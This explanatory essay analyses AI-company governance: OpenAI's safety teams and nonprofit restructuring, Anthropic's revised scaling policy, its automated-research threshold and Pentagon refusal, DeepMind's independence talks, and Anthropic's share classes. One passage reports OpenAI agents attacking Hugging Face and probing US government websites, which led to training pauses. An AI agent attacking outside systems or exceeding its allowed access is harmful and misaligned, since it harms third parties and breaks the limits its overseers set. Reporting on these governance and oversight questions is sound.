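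Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, told Bloomberg that people interested in safety had wanted significant resources for it and that "people interested in profits like Sam Altman didn't". Hinton has never worked at OpenAI, and managers could have refused to give safety researchers the chips for reasons other than greed. Serving ChatGPT's customers and training the next model required the same chips, and Altman could have believed that OpenAI would have no influence over safety if it fell behind Google.

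Competition explains why chips were scarce, but not why the safety team went without them. Leike's move to Anthropic, where he continued much the same research, suggests a real difference in priorities. One would expect that move from someone who left over the work itself, but many people leave over both the work and their colleagues, and Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time.

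The pledge was a public statement, so nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it. Inside the company, Sutskever was best placed to defend it because he led the team and sat on the board that supervised management. He lost his board seat in November 2023, in the crisis that ended with Altman's return.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team, AGI Readiness, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI dissolved her team as well in late 2024, and she left. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

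### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have received shares and become a very rich charity. But it would no longer have overseen the business, so a future nonprofit board could not have dismissed Altman as the old one had.

OpenAI argued that investors putting in large sums wanted ordinary shares and a simpler company. Sherwood News reported that missing a deadline to restructure by the end of 2025 could have lost OpenAI $20 billion from SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and wrecked its strained partnership with Microsoft. Sutskever, who had no reason to flatter Altman, said at the trial that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," which was the principle behind OpenAI's case.

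Opponents replied that the public relied on the structure to be sure OpenAI would keep to its mission. Former employees helped organise open letters titled *Not for Private Gain*, urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change. Dozens of Californian charities formed a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, and Musk was already suing the company.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had unusual leverage over OpenAI. Either could take it to court, because it is a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters and assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Neither official owned shares in OpenAI or bought its products, so the company could not win their agreement by offering better commercial terms, as it might with Microsoft.

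In May 2025, after talks with the offices of Delaware's and California's attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, OpenAI abandoned the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this decision to their "engagement and prompting". Taylor, writing for OpenAI in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), said the company had made several changes because of the talks and was better for it.

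OpenAI's later fundraising supports its claim that the restructuring would bring in money. By April 2026 it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). But it raised that money with the nonprofit still in control, so removing the nonprofit was evidently unnecessary. Investors seem to have cared more about getting shares without a cap on profits. Some of the new money also puts new pressure on OpenAI, since $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

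### What the attorneys general got

Delaware and California settled their conditions in October 2025. Delaware stated that it did not object, and California signed a contract with the nonprofit, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gets most of its powers from a special class of shares it holds.

| Subject | Condition | What it leaves open |
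|---|---|---|
| Control | Only the foundation appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The foundation's board may give up the special shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The directors must first recognise a decision as one about safety or security |
| Releases | The foundation's safety committee can require changes or halt a release, even of a model within the company's own risk limits | The committee need not publish its decisions |
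| Overlapping boards | The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one more foundation director must stay off the company's board | The other directors may sit on both |
| Outside oversight | California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission | The attorney general has no veto and would have to go to court |

The company also needs the foundation's written approval to sell its main assets or create new shares that vote on directors. Disputes with California go to a San Francisco court. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and an attorney general gains nothing obvious by releasing OpenAI from its promises, so the agreement is more durable than OpenAI's AGI clause with Microsoft. A future attorney general might still be less interested in enforcing those promises.

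The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. Its effect will depend on what the directors think the mission requires. Taylor writes that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more its foundation will have to spend on good causes. A director who believes that could approve a risky release without thinking about shareholders, because a delay would mean less money for medical research.

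By Tsebelis's reasoning, the foundation's veto added little protection at first, because nearly everyone on its board also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The old board arguably tried to impose its values in November 2023, but it was defeated, so the attempt hardly weakens his point.

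Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise *Not for Private Gain*, was less dismissive. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, he picks out the mission-only rule and the safety committee's powers as "silver linings". The committee already had those powers, however. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent and confirmed that it could delay a release. The attorneys general mainly made it harder for OpenAI to take those powers away.

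### The foundation's money and its powers

According to The American Bazaar, the foundation owned 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, and staff and outside investors owned 47%. Microsoft owned about 27%. The foundation's share was then worth about $130 billion. By the time of the trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers valued that share at $200 billion, which would be about 23% of the company's $852 billion value. The foundation can receive more shares if the company reaches a certain value.

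The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of the foundation's wealth exists only on paper, and that an early round of grants totaled $40.5 million, about 0.03% of its original stake in OpenAI. Orson Aguilar, one of the leaders of Eyes on OpenAI, asked in the Chronicle whether it was a real foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

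Schizer testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in the restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer asked him which part of its mission the nonprofit could not pursue for lack of money, and Schizer answered only that it could have had more. OpenAI had the stronger argument about money. However, the founders had created the nonprofit to control AGI as well as to share its benefits, and a foundation can fund a great deal of medical research without ever stopping a dangerous model.

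It is hard to tell whether the foundation has ever used its power over releases. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, refused to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy group critical of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or could "just be the words on paper".

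OpenAI did pause training in July 2026, after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It paused again in September because agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later it delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

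These decisions slowed OpenAI in a close race, so they are better evidence of restraint than its 2023 promises. They are weaker evidence that the foundation controls the company, because OpenAI attributed the Astra delay to its researchers' concerns. Its managers were also under pressure from lawmakers and the press, with a White House meeting on AI due the next day. The safety committee may have insisted on the delay or added nothing to the decision.

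Paul Christiano joined the committee that September as a more independent member. While at OpenAI, which he left in 2021, he helped develop the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. In Tsebelis's terms, a member like him makes a veto useful because he is likely to object when management would not.

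Christiano's appointment may also help OpenAI meet its promise to separate the two boards. Delaware asked for two foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, and he could be the second. California's contract refers to "one current NFP director" besides the chair, which seems to mean someone already serving in October 2025. If so, appointing him would meet Delaware's request but not the terms of California's contract.

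Halting a release is probably easier than dismissing a chief executive. Staff who would follow Altman to Microsoft are less likely to resign over a three-week delay, especially if their own safety colleagues asked for it. But if the committee had to remove a chief executive who ignored it, the foundation would face much the same threat of mass resignation as in 2023, from employees whose shares are now worth far more. Christiano asks the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't judge his own committee that way while its decisions stay secret.

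## Why did Anthropic drop one promise and keep another?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, less than two and a half years after making it. Its founders had left OpenAI together, largely over safety, so a shared motive was not enough to make the promise last. In the same period Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and it has stuck to that refusal even though the government labelled the company a security risk.

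### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. Once a model became dangerous enough to need the next level, Anthropic had to have those safeguards ready before going further. Otherwise, the 2023 text committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Scaling here means training more powerful models.

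Anthropic first had to move up a level in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that its models would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, which include tighter security against theft and filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic says it did this at reasonable cost, so the promise to pause was still untested. That month it also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from many users getting around the filters, and much less from theft.

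The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic widened over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the change. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, it had to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the American government to regulate.

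Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. That sentence gave little hint of how much depended on the exception.

### What version 3.0 changed

The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, with the version it replaced.

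| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, unless a less careful rival is getting there too | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Protecting models from theft by states | Required for more capable models | Recommended to the whole industry |
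| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Explain in detail how the company has made the risks acceptable | No such threshold |
| AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Stricter safeguards, never clearly defined | Security research, monitoring and testing; a "strong argument" for safety is only recommended |
| Goals | Outline safeguards two levels ahead | Publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals |
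| Reports | Report on the capabilities and safeguards of particular models | Report on overall risk every three to six months, including some unreleased models |
| Outside review | Seek outside experts' input | Have outsiders publish a review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted |

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model (one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must then match their precautions.

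Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which Anthropic expects, or if Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it concedes will often be the case. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if others were careless. It now starts from looser ones, which it will raise if others are careful or it has a clear lead. Anthropic can therefore proceed when the evidence about rivals is poor, whereas the old rule required it to wait.

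The rewrite did add one obstacle by requiring both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. But the board can change the policy after only consulting the trust, so in Tsebelis's terms the trust is a veto player for some decisions made under the policy but not for changes to it.

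### The version now in force

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In early December, it still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, as the current version.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, requires the company to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons or replace them with stronger ones. The company must publish regular risk reports and also an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. It must say where it has cut text from a public report and show the full report to at least 200 employees. In version 3.0, Anthropic had promised to show the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It said it changed this because the company had grown and some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

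Staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible. Since April, the text has also included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where no clause requires it to.

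The roadmap goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met some of them. One was to build a system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it had published its method of comparison in advance.

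### Anthropic's case for the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn. The board approved the new version unanimously.

Anthropic argues in the policy that what matters is the total risk from all developers. It reasons that if a careful company pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The careful team in the racing model reasoned similarly when it gave up most of its safety because it thought its rival was reckless. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

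Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a more detailed case in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped the AI testing nonprofit METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. He thinks they should get as much safety as possible for each unit of "business pain", because rules that burden companies heavily and achieve little provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

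By that standard, Karnofsky writes, the old policy worked when its targets were hard but achievable. Blocking dangerous answers took engineers, salespeople and outside partners with different priorities, and a published goal helped get them to cooperate. The next level was generally understood to require protecting models from theft by foreign states. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance they would need that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it in that time without stopping development, perhaps for years.

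He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. Anthropic could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but more than nine months after it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, and despite an expensive randomised trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. A company that stopped work on that basis might seem to be raising a false alarm.

His most worrying claim is that the penalty put pressure on Anthropic's own judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have severely damaged the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. Removing the penalty relieves this pressure, but so would letting someone outside the company decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has invited outsiders to comment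 on its decisions but still makes them itself.

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he stands to gain a great deal from the company's success. That is a reason to check his argument against the views of people without that stake.

### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the promise, but he still holds the company responsible for making one that people relied on. He writes that being right to break it "does not excuse you from its consequences". One consequence is that he now treats everything in the new policy as a statement of intent.

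Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic had led people to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented under Karnofsky's post there that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic so that it could not back out later. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had promoted such policies in a 2023 post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear".

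Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and that he never claimed Anthropic could not move them. Habryka replies that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky's writing from 2023 did include exceptions, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky was always clear with him. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, concedes that the company and many of its staff made the promise sound far more ironclad than it was. He calls this "pretty poor judgement".

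Dropping the promise matters because Anthropic had already benefited from it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, says the company and its staff used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas accepts that it played some part in recruitment. If so, some people took jobs at Anthropic partly because of a limit its leaders later removed.

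Chris Painter of METR told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and limiting risk were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds were meant to set off that alarm, though Karnofsky's experience with biological risk suggests they would have led to a long argument instead.

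Williams and Freund at first opposed the change but later came to support it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much danger it was adding. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals, and they fear that other companies will drop similar promises without adopting the risk reports.

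### The threshold arrives

The condition that worried Karnofsky came about within nine months. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a share filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

A company can meet this threshold if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means that two normal years of progress happen in one. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

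Anthropic redefined the threshold in February and revised it in April and July. Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after that revision, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used the private version of the report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

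Under the old policy, a doubling like this would have triggered the security requirements that Karnofsky thought impossible to meet without a pause. Anthropic would have had to stop or use its exception. Under the current policy, it must pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, test its models' alignment, and report on the results.

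A cynic would say that Anthropic removed the penalty just in time. Karnofsky could answer that he had predicted honesty would be easier once it no longer meant shutting down, and that Anthropic then announced the bad news. Both may be right. But the announcement is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because a company selling shares can get into serious legal trouble for hiding such news from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

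Meeting the threshold may not bring in outside reviewers either. The policy requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic does not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest release, has met the threshold by itself. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's work anyway. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore know that important evidence is missing but can't check the conclusion themselves.

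Then, on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped a promise to do something close to this. Mowshowitz had written in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real sacrifice to itself, he would say publicly that he had been wrong about the company.

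It is too early to hold him to that, since by early December the pause was only days old. The pause is also narrower than the old promise, which covered training as well as release. The risk from automated research arises mostly inside the company, and halting general releases does not by itself stop anyone there from using a new model. Still, Anthropic chose the pause when no promise clearly required one, so its leaders were evidently willing to accept some delay, but they had wanted to decide for themselves when to do so.

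### Competition, changed beliefs or motive?

Anthropic had neither new leaders nor a divided board, so the promise probably didn't fail because people with other aims took over. According to Thomas, staff could see early discussion of a similar rewrite by January 2025, more than a year before the actual one, and several of them publicly defended the result.

People who shared the founders' fear of catastrophe also disagreed about what to do. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause. The AI safety researcher known as davidad supported the change and argued that, in 2026, racing gave most people alive their best chance of a good outcome. They disagree about whether one company's pause would help, so knowing that someone fears a catastrophe doesn't help much in predicting which promises they will keep.

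Competition is a better explanation. Anthropic kept the strict safeguards as recommendations for everyone and promised to match rivals who adopt them, as one would expect from a company that objects to following them alone. But Anthropic said the dangerous situation had not yet arisen, so the competitive pressure came from what it believed its rivals would do.

Some people with nothing to gain found the reasoning convincing, which is some evidence that those beliefs were honest. Williams and Freund largely accept it, and even Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable". The pattern of changes is less reassuring, since an honest change of mind should tighten some expensive rules too. Anthropic added reports, reviews and goals, which take staff time and are sometimes embarrassing, and it removed the one requirement that might have cost it months or years of sales. Its spokespeople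 also stressed different reasons. In the official announcement, Anthropic blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among other things, and Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the environment would be like. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's leaders expected to lose their place among the leading developers if they paused, and believed that this would make the world less safe. Their motive contributed to that belief. Someone who joins a race to make it safer has a principled reason, as well as a financial one, to drop any promise that might take them out of it.

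### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). Anthropic did not back down, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger the government's systems. A company with this label can lose its government contracts, and the label can deter other contractors from working with it.

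The government made parallel designations under two laws, and the courts have so far ruled differently on them. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

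In September, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any developer that keeps enough control over a model to enforce limits on its use. If the ruling survives, a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon may be better off without the control it would need to keep a promise like Anthropic's.

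### Why the refusal held

The refusal was formally no stronger than the promise to pause, since Anthropic could have dropped either without anyone else's permission. It also did no more to solve the problem of careless rivals. If Anthropic won't supply a model for autonomous weapons, another developer may, so the refusal might not prevent any weapons from being built. Kaplan's argument that stopping alone helps nobody would seem to apply here too, but Anthropic still refused.

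One difference is that the refusal was narrow. It covered two uses by one customer, and Anthropic was responding to a concrete request. It did not have to measure a model's abilities or guess what its rivals would build next year, though lawyers can argue over what counts as mass surveillance. Mowshowitz says he has much more hope for a company taking a particular stand now than for one promising to take it later.

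Refusing only two uses also suited Amodei's aims. Refusing all military work would have conflicted with keeping America ahead of authoritarian states, and accepting every use would have been hard to reconcile with limiting AI-driven repression. A company interested only in revenue would have had little reason to fight over two uses, so the refusal is better evidence of motive than anything in the safety policy.

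Staff and reputation probably mattered too. Employees who feared a catastrophe could accept the end of the pause promise because their colleagues argued that it would make the world safer. That argument would have been harder to make for mass surveillance, and employees who objected could easily have found work elsewhere. Mowshowitz and the journalist Garrison Lovely praised Anthropic for standing up to the government but condemned it for abandoning the pause. Giving way on both within a few weeks would have left it with little credibility among people who care about safety, including many it hopes to hire.

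The refusal also hurt Anthropic much less than a long pause would have. The company lost business with one very powerful customer, but it could still train its best models and sell them to others. Its value more than doubled between the rewrite and June, so the dispute evidently didn't scare investors away. We don't know whether Anthropic would have kept refusing if it had needed to accept the Pentagon's terms to stay at the frontier.

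## Can a trust or a separate board hold a company to its purpose?

A company's leaders can drop a commitment such as Anthropic's promise to pause whenever they like unless someone else has power over them. One remedy is to give that power to people who neither run the company nor profit from it. DeepMind's founders asked for a similar arrangement when they sold the company to Google. Anthropic's founders set up a body of such people themselves, and then gave themselves special voting rights before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

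### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to 1843 magazine's *DeepMind and Google*. The founders wanted Google's money and computing power for their research, but they wanted a say in how Google used the results. As conditions of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. For years Google did not disclose who sat on the board, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the board was doing anything.

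DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. They proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-off and a legal form used by nonprofit groups, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that independence made little sense after it had invested so much in the lab.

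According to Fudzilla (2021), Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks had failed. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Its members included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind founder who had moved to Google. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join.

Google had a review board, but most of its members worked for the company they were supposed to check. By Tsebelis's reasoning, the board added little protection, because Google's executives presumably wanted much the same things as Google.

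The founders and Google argued for so long because they disagreed about who should control advanced AI, but Google won because it owned the company. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Seven years later, they could threaten little more than to leave. Hassabis stayed, perhaps because he cared more about the research than about the lab's legal form, or because he thought he could influence Google better from inside.

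DeepMind has moved closer to its parent since then. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was giving up the title of DeepMind chief executive and that nobody else would take it. Google said he was taking on an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

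### How Anthropic divides power

Anthropic also took money from Google, but on very different terms. After the listing, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owned 14.6%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Neither company's shares carry a vote on general matters, so neither can do to Anthropic what Google did to DeepMind.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust's special class of stock before the listing, when it closed a funding round in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust would gain the right to elect more directors as the company passed set dates and funding totals. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

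The founders' special share is new. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes before. The shares started trading on 19 November. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock Anthropic now has and the rules attached to them.

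| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
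| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

Shareholders use the general vote to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose and to decide most other questions put to them. The founders keep their 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells. According to the prospectus, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

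The trust elected a majority of the board before the listing, so outside investors could not have taken over the board anyway. The founders' share protects them in the general vote and gives them more power within the company. Before the listing, according to loops, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, and investors with preferred shares elected a third director, Yasmin Razavi. The founders' votes now decide all three seats.

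The founders would have asked for this share whether they wanted to protect a mission or to hold power. But its terms do limit any one founder's power. Elon Musk had wanted a majority of OpenAI for himself, whereas Anthropic's seven founders have to share theirs.

### If the trust and the founders disagree

Anthropic's trustees have no general power to stop the founders from releasing a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. By contrast, the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release itself.

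Sharma notes that Anthropic's safety policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and another executive, the responsible scaling officer. The trust can veto risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals' models, but the board could remove that veto without the trust's consent. The veto is the clearest basis for the claim in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) that the trust can stop company decisions.

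In other cases the trustees have to work through the board, where they need four votes out of seven. The trust elects three directors, and the founders' votes decide another three seats, Ortutay reports. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal. If the other six vote with whichever side chose them, the seventh director casts the deciding vote.

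Even the trust's three directors may not vote as the trustees wish, because directors must use their own judgement. The trustees can remove them afterwards, but as Gadinis told Ortutay, "they may not be able to remove a majority".

A vacancy could favour the founders. Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's four seats in May 2026, and the trust still had not filled it by early October. According to loops, the rules then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he would have decided a three-to-three vote. If that rule still applied after the listing, the founders could gain from an empty seventh seat, and their committee could keep it empty by rejecting every nominee.

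The seventh director would matter just as much if the founders wanted to end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Their 50.1% is enough to meet Delaware's requirement of a majority of the voting stock, but the board has to propose the change first. If the trust's three directors refused to propose it, the founders would need the seventh director's vote.

If four directors turned against Dario Amodei, they could presumably dismiss him as chief executive, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. But the founders would still control three seats, so they could keep him on the board even if they couldn't give him his job back.

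### If the founders disagree with each other

The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. A majority of those who remain in the group decides how to cast the 50.1%. With all seven in the group, a majority is four, so the two Amodeis would need two of the others to vote with them.

If no majority can agree, the founders' share has its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose 60% of Class A votes favour selling the company and 40% oppose it. Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, so it contributes 29.94 percentage points in favour. The founders' share contributes 60% of the remaining 50.1%, or 30.06 points. The total in favour is 60%, the same as if the founders' share did not exist.

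Ordinary shareholders would therefore decide the outcome if the founders were deadlocked. The founders would still have some influence, since each owns about 240 million Class A shares, but outside investors could settle questions that they normally cannot. This gives the founders a strong reason to resolve their quarrels. A personal feud could also weaken Anthropic's protection against investors, even if all seven founders still wanted the same things from AI.

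Seven founders can deadlock only if some abstain or want a third option, but six could split evenly. If only three remained, two of them could cast 50.1% of the general vote. The founders' share lapses once there have been fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic after enough founders have left.

### If the founders and staff oppose the trust

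Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have Class E shares for exceptional questions like this. Anthropic restricts these shares to "certain limited matters", but its summary of the share classes does not specify what majority of the staff the founders would need.

The trust's original design allowed a supermajority of stockholders to overrule the trustees by changing the trust and its powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by John Morley and co-authors who worked on the design with the company, describes this as a safeguard in case the trustees acted badly. The required majority would grow over time, because the company would learn from experience and would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

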